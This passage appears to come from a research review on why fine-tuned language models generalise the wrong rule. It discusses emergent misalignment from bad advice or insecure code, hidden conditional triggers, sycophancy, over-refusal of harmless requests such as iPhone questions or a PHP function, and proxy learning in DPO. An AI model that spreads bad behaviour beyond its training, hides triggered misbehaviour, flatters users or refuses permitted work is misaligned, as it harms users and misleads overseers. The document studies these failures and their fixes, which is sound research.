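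Response length can affect how easily a misaligned model appears to recover. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. After 40 good examples, the model seemed repaired, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. Their experiments did reproduce the original spread of misalignment from financial advice to general questions, so the length difference casts more doubt on how easily the model can be repaired than on the spread itself. It is also a reason for caution about Wang et al.'s finding that a few hundred harmless examples restore alignment.

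The test questions are another problem. Most studies use the eight questions from the original work, which Schreiber and Goldstein say were chosen because the answers were interesting. A set of 48 questions chosen in advance gave a misalignment rate of 6%, compared with 20% for the eight. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the measured rate in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. According to *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a small model fine-tuned on ordinary harmless datasets can also register as misaligned under the usual method.

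In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) respond with a larger benchmark of 3,202 test items. The items cover eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and exclude the subject of the fine-tuning data. Models that misbehaved at similar overall rates did so in quite different ways, so "behave badly in general" loosely describes several outcomes.

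These criticisms make any single percentage hard to trust, including the 40% for medical advice. The contrast between 40% and zero is more reliable because the models were trained on the same bad advice and tested on general questions in the same way.

### A narrower rule with the wrong condition

Researchers disagree about whether mixing good examples into the training data (interleaving) prevents emergent misalignment. Soligo's team found that a model could stay broadly misaligned even when five-sixths of the data was good advice. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) used a much smaller share of good data, adding one ordinary request with a good answer for every five examples of bad advice. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered misaligned answers to general questions from 34–38% to 2–6%, but the model still gave bad advice on the trained subject more than 90% of the time. The two teams used different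 models and data. The study of interleaving found that no single property of the added data explains why results differ, and it attributes much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts.

A low rate of misaligned answers can also be misleading, because the model may have learned to misbehave only under a condition that the test never meets. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The harmless recipes were inconsistent with the rule "always behave badly", but all the recipes were consistent with "behave badly around fish", which is still much broader than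 poisoning a recipe.

The hidden effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code seemed well behaved on the general questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt asked for them in the form of a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues found similar hidden triggers after inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts include an added instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable.

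Mai and Kaczér treat the broader rule as a problem of missing counterexamples. In their training mixture, users who described a security, legal or medical situation always got bad advice. They therefore copied half of the good examples and added to each copy a sentence from the bad-advice data in which a user describes their situation, leaving the request and the good answer unchanged. The copies replaced the other half of the good examples to keep the amount of data constant.

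The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions that followed a sentence about the trained subject.

| Added to the bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary requests with good answers | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half replaced by copies with everyday situations | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half replaced by copies with situations from the bad-advice data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

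Copies without an added sentence made almost no difference, so the gain came from the sentences and not from repeating good answers. Sentences about everyday life gave most of the benefit, even though they had rarely triggered bad answers in the first place, so these copies probably taught the model to base its answer on the request, whatever came before it. The model still gave bad advice when a user asked for advice on the trained subject, as the narrow rule requires.

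The experiment covers one small model, and the test sentences came from the same subjects as the copied ones. Even so, it shows that a few hundred well-chosen counterexamples can do what a thousand ordinary good examples can't. The medical model trained with a penalty scored zero on general questions, but this experiment raises the possibility that a similar sentence about a medical situation might still trigger the measured behavior.

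### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

The fish and code results suggest that misalignment is stronger near the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues measured this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They used each model's activations before fine-tuning to compute how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer with the strongest correlation, so the link for a single prompt is probably weaker.

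Format also affects how far misalignment spreads. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code or code as advice, the code version produced about half as much misalignment on the usual questions. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* finds that misalignment spreads more when training and test prompts have a similar structure.

This makes it doubtful that the model learns an unconditional rule. Models told in a system prompt to be evil showed no consistent relation between harmfulness and a prompt's distance from the training data, as would be expected if they followed such a rule. A fine-tuned model seems to follow a rule between a narrow one and an unconditional one, such as "behave badly, and more so when the prompt resembles the training data". Li and colleagues also found that the internal direction behind the misbehaviour differs between datasets.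 In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction learned from insecure code raised misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Soligo and colleagues had reported that different datasets lead to the same direction, but that may hold only for similar datasets.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues asked in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026) whether the rate of bad behaviour in one subject predicts the rate in another. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on unsafe or sycophantic advice and varied the training settings. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line:

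Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>other</sub>) ≈ *α* + *β* · Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>trained</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>trained</sub> is the rate of bad answers on the trained subject and *p*<sub>other</sub> is the rate on another subject. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope *β* describes how strongly the behaviour carries over to the other subject. With invented values of *α* = −1 and *β* = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so for 16% of questions on the other subject. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would do so for 34% of questions on the other subject.

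For unsafe medical advice and questions about home repairs, a single line explained 97% of the variation across models and settings. In a stricter test, which fit the line without one model and then predicted that model's results, the median share of variation explained was 67% for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. There were exceptions, such as one model whose slope from extreme sports to medical questions was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

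Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly left the same trade-off, in which a model that spread the behaviour less also learned it less well. This fits poorly with Schreiber and Goldstein's success with stopping training early, but their models were often much larger, and insecure code is further from general conversation than one kind of advice is from another.

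The choice of layers did change the slope. From medical advice to home repairs, it was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. A developer could train only the last three layers to teach a behaviour with less spread, at least for unsafe advice. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

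All the subjects in this study were kinds of advice, so the line is weak evidence about more distant behaviour, such as a wish for world domination. Researchers also have to fit a new line for each pair of subjects, by testing several models on both subjects, before they can predict how the next model will behave.

### Could a refusal rule lose its condition too?

None of these experiments trained a model to refuse harmful requests, so any conclusion about refusal is an inference. "Refuse" may be easier to learn than "refuse if the request is harmful", just as "behave badly" is easier to learn than "give bad advice if the question is medical". If so, some overrefusal could occur because the model learned the condition only loosely, even without a proxy such as the word "kill".

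The refusals of maths problems in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* may be an example, since those problems hardly resemble harmful requests. Like the penalty in the medical experiment, the remedy López-Ávila and colleagues used for political refusals kept predictions on harmless requests close to the original ones.

Refusal differs from bad advice in that safety data usually include harmless requests with answers, which contradict a rule of refusing everything. But the fish recipes suggest that a model trained on such data can still learn too broad a condition, such as "refuse anything that resembles the harmful requests". Harmless requests that closely match the harmful ones would narrow the condition further, as the copied situations did for bad advice.

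There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they couldn't answer. When the safety training came first, the models became much worse at answering ordinary factual questions, which the paper interprets as a broad suppression of answering. Training in the opposite order avoided this, so the harmful requests alone can't be the cause. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) finds that removing refusals can also have effects beyond the intended area, with models trained to stop refusing in one area sometimes becoming misaligned in others.

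In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, the model learned too narrow a refusal rule. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The instruction was a sentence the model could easily detect, much like the strange system prompts that kept misalignment narrow. Harmful intent has no fixed wording, so a model is more likely to learn that condition too broadly.

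## Do preference training and reinforcement learning choose differently?

In most of the experiments so far, models learned by imitating one response to each prompt. Preference training adds a second response that the model learns to avoid, and the contrast could help it find the intended feature. If both responses have the same length, for example, length can't explain why one is better. But preferred responses often differ from rejected ones in length, tone or formatting, and then the model also learns the proxy from the contrast.

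Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common form of preference training. For a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, the loss is −ln *σ*(*m*), with

*m* = *β* · [ ln( *π*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*⁺ | *x*) ) − ln( *π*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*⁻ | *x*) ) ]

Here *π* is the probability the model gives to a response, and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before this training. The margin *m* measures how far training has moved the model towards *y*⁺ and away from *y*⁻. The function *σ*(*m*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to the copy.

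Suppose *y*⁺ refuses to help with a burglary and *y*⁻ helps. Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of *y*⁺ and halves that of *y*⁻, the bracket equals ln 4, about 1.39. With *β* = 0.1, the margin is then 0.139 and the loss is 0.63.

Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so a feature of the prompt alone cancels out of the comparison. The word "kill" in the prompt can affect the margin only in combination with a feature of the response, as in "refuses a request that contains a violent word".

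### How a proxy gains weight

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse DPO in a simple model that scores a response as a weighted sum of its features. They call intended features "causal" and proxy features "spurious". For example, quality could be the intended feature and length the proxy. For each pair, Δ<sub>Q</sub> is the preferred response's quality minus the rejected one's, and Δ<sub>L</sub> is the same difference in length. If *θ*<sub>Q</sub> and *θ*<sub>L</sub> are the changes in the two weights since the start of training, the margin is *β*(*θ*<sub>Q</sub>Δ<sub>Q</sub> + *θ*<sub>L</sub>Δ<sub>L</sub>).

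A training step on one pair moves the weights in proportion to

*β* · (1 − *σ*(*m*)) · (Δ<sub>Q</sub>, Δ<sub>L</sub>)

At the start, the middle factor is ½ for every pair, so the first step on the whole dataset moves the weights in proportion to the average differences, *μ*<sub>Q</sub> and *μ*<sub>L</sub>. If preferred responses are longer on average, the model starts to favour longer responses immediately.

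Later steps can correct this. While margins are small, 1 − *σ*(*m*) is close to ½ − *m*/4, and the weights stop moving when

*C*<sub>QQ</sub> *θ*<sub>Q</sub> + *C*<sub>QL</sub> *θ*<sub>L</sub> = (2/*β*) *μ*<sub>Q</sub>

*C*<sub>QL</sub> *θ*<sub>Q</sub> + *C*<sub>LL</sub> *θ*<sub>L</sub> = (2/*β*) *μ*<sub>L</sub>

*C*<sub>QQ</sub> and *C*<sub>LL</sub> are the averages of Δ<sub>Q</sub>² and Δ<sub>L</sub>², and *C*<sub>QL</sub> is the average of Δ<sub>Q</sub> · Δ<sub>L</sub>, which shows how closely the two differences go together. Solving for length gives

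*θ*<sub>L</sub> = (2/*β*) · (*μ*<sub>L</sub> − *C*<sub>QL</sub> *μ*<sub>Q</sub>/*C*<sub>QQ</sub>) / (*C*<sub>LL</sub> − *C*<sub>QL</sub>²/*C*<sub>QQ</sub>)

As an invented example, let *μ*<sub>Q</sub> = 0.10, *μ*<sub>L</sub> = 0.08, *C*<sub>QQ</sub> = *C*<sub>LL</sub> = 1 and *C*<sub>QL</sub> = 0.5. The numerator is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03 and the denominator is 0.75, so the weight on length is 0.04, in units of 2/*β*. The weight on quality is 0.08 in the same units. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change one number at a time.

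| | *μ*<sub>L</sub> | *C*<sub>QL</sub> | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Mean difference only | 0.08 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Correlation only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.133 | −0.067 |
| Routes cancel | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0 |

Moya and colleagues identify two ways a proxy gains weight, through a mean difference in the proxy between preferred and rejected responses and through correlation with the intended feature, which they call leakage. Here, correlation reduces the weight on length from 0.08 to 0.04, although the term "leakage" suggests an increase. With correlation alone, the equations give length a negative weight because longer responses tend to be better, yet preferred responses are not longer on average than rejected ones.

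The cancellation in the last row has an ordinary cause, but the paper treats it as a rare coincidence by proving that the proxy's weight is "generically" not zero. If annotators respond only to quality, and the expected difference in length is half the difference in quality, preferred responses will be longer by exactly 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and length will keep no weight. It keeps a positive weight only if preferred responses are longer than their quality explains. This could happen because annotators like long responses, although Moya and colleagues assume that they don't, or because length carries information about quality that the model's quality feature misses.

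The same equations apply to violent wording (the proxy) and harmful intent (the intended feature). Suppose each pair contrasts a refusal with an answer, and the preferred response is always the right one for the user's intent. The difference in the intended feature is then +1 for every pair, while the difference in the proxy is +1 on matching cases and −1 on conflict cases. If 1% of cases conflict, *μ* for the proxy and its correlation with the intended feature are both 0.98, so the two routes cancel and all the weight ends up on intent.

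Real training may stop long before that. The first step gives the wording 98% as much weight as the intent. By the same approximation, the model then learns what the two features share 99 times as fast as what separates them, so a short run would leave their weights nearly equal. If there are no conflict cases, which Moya and colleagues exclude, the equations have no single solution. In that case, training from zero would weight the two features in proportion to their size, as with the probes in the 37-feature study.

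### Why more data of the same kind may not help

The averages in these equations are properties of the data source, so a larger sample only makes the estimates of them more precise. In the first row of the table, the weights settle at 0.08 and 0.04 however many pairs the developer collects. If preferred responses later become shorter instead of longer, so that *μ*<sub>L</sub> is −0.08, the average margin falls from 0.0224 to 0.0096.

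Moya and colleagues prove a general version by splitting a model's shortfall under new conditions into two parts. One comes from estimating the weights on a limited sample, and it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The other comes from the change in conditions, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

In the poison example, by contrast, more data eventually favoured the intent rule, because that rule predicted every label and the topic added no further information. More data does not correct the problem when the proxy still helps predict preferences after the model has used the intended feature as well as it can.

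Their experiment with a small neural network is probably such a case. The network saw a scrambled mixture of intended and proxy features, and the researchers tested it with the proxy's correlation reversed. Accuracy stayed at about 25% whether the network had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. The paper's settings appear to make one proxy a much more precise measure of quality than all ten intended features together. If so, using the proxy was the best strategy on the training data, as with the surgeons' ink marks described by D'Amour and colleagues, and training on more of the same data could not correct it.

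The theory also applies only in a narrow range of cases. Training in the simple model changes only the weights of fixed features, whereas a language model can form new features. The equations hold only for small margins, and a small *β* does not guarantee small margins, because *β* cancels out of their final values. The margins stay small only if the features predict the preferences weakly. In the worked example, a typical margin is about 0.2, because the average differences of 0.10 and 0.08 are small compared with typical differences of about 1, and annotators often prefer the worse response. In tests on linear models, the equations matched the learned weights when margins were small but underestimated the weight on the proxy when margins were larger. The result about new conditions also assumes that the features and weights are limited in size and that training and deployment data are not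 too different.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of responses with equal value but different proxy features. They choose the "preferred" response of each tie at random and leave the DPO loss unchanged.

A model that favours longer responses might have a margin of 1 on such a pair. Its loss is 0.31 when the random label marks the longer response as preferred and 1.31 when it marks the shorter one, an average of 0.81. With a margin of 0, the loss would be 0.69 either way. Training therefore reduces the margin, and because the responses are equally good, it does so by reducing the weight on length.

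In the equations, ties increase *C*<sub>LL</sub> relative to the other terms. If 30% of the pairs in the worked example are ties whose lengths differ by 1, the weight on length falls from 0.04 to 0.025. If the lengths differ by 2, it falls to 0.012, and the weight on quality rises from 0.08 to 0.094. The proof that ties always help requires an extra condition, which excludes designs where the ties indirectly strengthen the pull towards the proxy.

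The developer doesn't have to know which proxy the model uses, as long as the tied responses differ in it. The method suits habits such as apologising or hedging, because a refusal can be equally good with or without an apology. It is harder to use against a proxy in the request. Answering "How do I kill a Python process?" is clearly better than refusing, so the two responses are not tied, and the answer should be labelled as preferred, as in any ordinary counterexample. To target violent wording with a tie, a developer would need a violently worded request for which refusing and answering are equally acceptable, and the safety policy should leave few of those.

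### Choosing between two hotels

The paper's language-model experiment uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from Meta. Given a description of a traveller and two hotels, the model has to choose the better hotel. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determine the right answer. In training, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size, number of employees and a few other details had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value, even though they don't affect the right answer.

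The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 pairs, either alone or with added ties that made up 30% of the enlarged dataset. In the "strong" ties, the two hotels were nearly equal in value but had opposite extremes of every proxy, assigned at random. In the "weak" ties, the proxies followed the small remaining difference in value. Each test had 2,000 pairs.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
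|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| Weak ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| Strong ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

(The 74.00% is lower than the model's accuracy on either hotel option taken separately, 74.48% and 77.81%. That is possible only if some replies chose neither hotel, or if one of the figures is wrong.)

Without ties, the model clearly relied on the proxies, since its accuracy fell by 28 percentage points when the correlation reversed. But it still got nearly two thirds of the reversed pairs right, whereas a model that used only the proxies would have got almost all of them wrong. It did so even though the training data contained almost no evidence to separate the real attributes from the proxies. The model may have learned in pretraining that price and distance matter to travellers. It may also have already favoured new buildings and premium chains,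 which are reasonable grounds for choosing a real hotel.

Models trained with ties saw about 2,100 more pairs, and the experiment had no control with the same number of extra ordinary pairs. But extra data can't explain why models trained with strong ties did almost 10 points better on reversed pairs than those trained with weak ties. In a separate series, accuracy on reversed pairs rose from 64.1% without ties to about 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data and 86.4% when they made up half.

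With strong ties, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. If training had only lowered the weight on every proxy, the reversed test should have been at least as hard as the one with no correlation. The model probably did better because one hotel in each strong tie had every advantage and the other had none. These ties teach the model that the advantages don't matter as a set, but it can still favour large lobbies if it penalises another advantage by the same amount. This is consistent with the paper's theory, in which ties reduce weight only along the directions in which the tied responses differ. Varying the proxies independently might work better.

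### Do different training methods favour the same feature?

Apart from its frozen reference model, the DPO loss is that of an ordinary binary classifier whose input is the difference between two responses. It would therefore be surprising if DPO gave a model a very different order of preference among features than supervised training does. The 37-feature study found no such difference. In its behavioural tests, the model followed the feature that had won the labelling contest about 90% of the time, whether it was trained with supervised learning or DPO.

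The study also tested reward models, which learn from preference pairs to score responses. When quality and a style feature varied together in those pairs, the styles that models tended to learn in the labelling tests also determined the reward model's scores. The DPO comparison covered only feature pairs in which models clearly favoured one feature, so the training method could still affect which feature a model learns when the two are closely matched.

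Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from single responses marked good or bad). They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets. Each dataset had two versions, one with a misleading pattern in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%. The table gives average accuracy across the three models, first at 10% and then at 90%.

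| Task and pattern in the correct responses | Supervised | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contain an irrelevant word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Maths: answer is always from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Document questions: contain an irrelevant word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 31.1% → 30.6% | 30.5% → 30.7% |
| Document questions: contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
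| Document questions: answer comes late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
| Document questions: reply is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |

The remaining three datasets tested instructions such as a word limit. Most models scored close to zero on two of them, and the third showed only modest changes.

The paper concludes that no method is best overall. DPO and KTO did better on maths, and supervised training did better on document questions. But these differences already existed at 10%, so they mostly reflect how well each method teaches the task. The change from 10% to 90% is a better measure of how much the pattern misled the model. For irrelevant words and dates, the clearest proxies, no method's accuracy changed by more than 2.4 percentage points. The paper suggests that such cues mislead supervised training more easily in maths,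 yet its maths accuracy rose.

Supervised training changed the most in both large drops, but it was also the strongest treatment, with three passes through the data instead of one and a learning rate almost seven times that of DPO. DPO may look robust partly because it changed the models less. The fall from 46.5% to 10.8% is also a different kind of failure. The model had learned to give the reply that made up most of its training data, much as models trained only on refusals came to refuse almost everything.

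Differences in the tests could explain the rest of the disagreement with the hotel experiment. Shuieh and colleagues measured whether responses were correct. Adding an unnecessary date doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so a model could learn the proxy completely without losing accuracy. In the hotel test, the proxies and the real attributes led to different recommendations, so a model that followed the proxies gave a wrong answer.

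### Extractable features under reinforcement learning

Developers can also train a reward model on preference pairs and use it as the grader in reinforcement learning. Moya and colleagues show that the usual reward-model loss is the DPO loss with *β* = 1 and no frozen copy, so a reward model can learn the same proxies. Reinforcement learning could then exaggerate them. If the reward model favours apologies, the language model can earn a higher reward by apologising more than any response in the preference data did.

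In 2023, Cruz and colleagues ran an early test of whether Lovering and colleagues' account of supervised training also held for reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the intended feature was present in the prompt and negatively if it was absent. Another model judged the tone of the continuation. In one task, the prompt began with a score out of ten. The intended feature was a score above six, and the proxy was the word "review" before the score.

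As in supervised training, the model needed more counterexamples when the intended feature was harder to extract. To handle prompts with only the proxy, it needed counterexamples in 1% of the data for a task about the words "film" and "movie", 5% for the task with scores, and 50% for a task that involved counting spaces. Training never included prompts with only the intended feature, and extra counterexamples clearly helped on those prompts only in the task with scores. In the other tasks, the model may have learned to write positively only when both features were present.

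Reinforcement learning was also less reliable in the hardest task. With many counterexamples, GPT-2 earned little reward on prompts with both features, apparently because it always wrote negative reviews. At a 50% share of counterexamples, this policy was correct for three quarters of the training prompts. The error was much larger than in the supervised experiments, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be less likely to find the best policy.

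They also discarded runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, arguing that developers would discard such models too. The results therefore describe successful runs rather than what training typically produces. The two methods were not compared on the same model and tasks, so the experiment supports a similar trend but can't show whether reinforcement learning needs more counterexamples than preference training.

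None of these studies trained the same model on the same refusal data with each method and then tested both kinds of conflict case. Until someone does, a developer has little reason to expect that switching methods will correct a proxy that the data leave in place. Later training doesn't necessarily remove such a proxy either, since some wrong cues in the open model Tülu 3 persisted through reinforcement learning.

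## Can a wrong cue be traced to the data that taught it?

Researchers who build their own training data know in advance which features compete, but a developer who sees a finished model refuse a harmless request doesn't know which feature of the request triggered the refusal. To correct the model, the developer has to find that feature and the training examples, out of perhaps a million, that linked it to refusal. Murray and colleagues built a tool for each task. SURF looks for prompts that make a model fail in a specified way, and TURF looks for training examples that may have caused the failure.

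Wrong cues start with the way developers assemble training data. A collection usually consists of separate datasets, or "chunks", each made for one purpose, such as coding or refusing harmful requests. Each chunk also has its own vocabulary and formatting, which therefore co-occur with the chunk's behaviour throughout the collection. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a causal version of this account, in which the curator's intent determines both the task and the persona behind the example responses, so the two are correlated even if neither causes the other.

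### How SURF searches for failures

SURF starts with a written description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and a large set of prompt attributes, such as "the query is about cars". A language model extracted these attributes from the training prompts of Tülu 3. In each round, SURF draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts, and a language model writes prompts that fit them. The tested model replies, and a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100, where anything above 70 is a clear failure. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and gives each attribute *a* the weight

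*w*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *s*<sub>*j*</sub> · **1**[*a* ∈ *A*<sub>*j*</sub>]

Here *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is the score of a kept prompt, *A*<sub>*j*</sub> is its set of attributes, and the last factor is 1 if the prompt has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the kept prompts score 90, 80 and 40, the first two mention money, and the third is in Russian. Money then has a weight of 170 and Russian a weight of 40, so the next round draws money about four times as often as Russian.

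The table shows how many of the 75 prompts that the search finally selected for each model and failure really produced that failure.

| Model | Refused a harmless request | Wrongly contradicted the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% |

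These rates don't apply to ordinary use. With typical settings, 15 parallel searches of up to 20 rounds generate as many as 108,000 prompts, and 75 is less than 0.1% of that. A model that wrongly refuses one harmless request in a thousand could therefore score 100%. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests slightly more often than Sonnet 4.5, the opposite of the order here. Both results can be right if Sonnet's few refusals cluster where a search can find them. Opus 4.5 was also the judge, at least for contradictions, and a model may judge its own behaviour too favourably.

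Murray and colleagues rephrased the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 replies to each version. The models still failed in tens of percent of cases for nearly every type of failure. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the Claude models fail much less often.

In one refused request, a user asked Sonnet 4.5 for a PHP function called "purchaseVoucher" that would work exactly like an existing function called "getInvoiceList". Sonnet called this "extremely dangerous and likely illegal". Murray and colleagues attribute the refusal to the financial vocabulary, and Sonnet's reply does mention invoices and payments, but they don't report trying the same request with neutral function names. The request is also slightly odd, since a function for buying vouchers has no obvious reason to list invoices.

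An arithmetic example is better evidence that wording determines the answer. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In 20 repeats of each wording of a similar question, Haiku said no every time to "Does 2+5=7?", 90% of the time to "Is the statement 2+5=7 true?", and never to "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The sum is always the same, so the wording must make the difference, but no simple rule about wording fits all the results. Anthropic hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't look for the cause there.

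### How TURF searches the training data

Tülu 3 is more useful for this purpose because its developer, the research institute Ai2, released all the model's training data. The supervised fine-tuning set has about 940,000 examples. A language model prepares it for TURF by writing ten short descriptions of each prompt and ten of each response. TURF then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters by meaning.

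To trace a failure, TURF has one judge model describe the bad response without being told what is wrong with it. A second judge picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data and counts how often each prompt cluster occurs alongside them. It identifies the failing prompt's highest-count attribute as the trigger.

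SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate language. TURF linked this to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

Another failure is that Tülu 3 sometimes says Ai2 made other companies' models. This came from a chunk of only 212 examples. The whole dataset has a similar number of identity prompts, 220 or about 0.02% of the data, which teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it. As with bad medical advice, the model seems to have learned a broader rule than the data require, in this case "Ai2 makes AI models".

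A keyword search was enough to trace the clearest case of a wrong refusal cue. Tülu 3 refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Its training data contain several refusals to give technical details of that phone, apparently to teach the model not to reveal confidential information. The product name seems to have become a refusal trigger.

### What a high count leaves open

A high count shows that a feature is common among prompts that received the behaviour, but a model can use the feature to predict the behaviour only if the behaviour is more common in prompts with the feature than in those without it. Suppose 80% of coding prompts are polite, and so are 80% of all other prompts. Politeness would have a count of about 800 out of 1,000, but it wouldn't help predict whether to write code. TURF, as described, doesn't correct for how common a cluster is overall. The figure for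 "elucidate" is more informative because it shows where the word occurs, though it should still be compared with the share of coding examples in the full dataset.

Even a real association in the training data may not be the cause of the model's behaviour. Changing the prompt can show whether the model reacts to a feature. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for writing formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses use SymPy, a Python algebra package. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it may make up SymPy's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths questions without changing their meaning, the model's use of SymPy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell.

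This test shows that LaTeX affects the behaviour but not that the suspected dataset is responsible, since Tülu 3's base model could have learned the association in pretraining. In a similar experiment that included another model for comparison, Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, which often call for one-word answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2 7B's results hardly changed. The format therefore doesn't make the questions harder for every model, although the two models also differ in their pretraining.

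Only retraining on changed data tests the data directly. The table shows which kinds of evidence Murray and colleagues report for each case.

| Behaviour of Tülu 3 | Suspected cue | Changed the prompt | Retrained on changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes unrequested code | Elaborate vocabulary | No | No |
| Says Ai2 made other models | Question about an AI's maker | No | No |
| Refuses harmless questions | "iPhone 13" | No | No |
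| Invents tool output | LaTeX | Yes | No |
| Answers without reasoning | Data-extraction format | Yes | No |
| Ends with "I hope it is correct" | Two-part maths question | No | Yes |
| Denies true claims | Question about an invention | No | Yes |

### Retraining without the suspect examples

The most detailed retraining test concerns questions about inventions. CoCoNot, a part of Tülu 3's training data, has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users and reject false assumptions. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as James Watt and the airplane, and the response corrects the user. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

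The 250 examples contain no true claims in this format, so a model can fit them by denying every claim about an invention. Murray and colleagues trained models on varying numbers of false claims with corrections and true claims with proper answers, then measured how often each model denied true claims. Removing false claims and adding true ones each reduced this error. All the models kept the intended behaviour, rejecting more than 90% of false claims.

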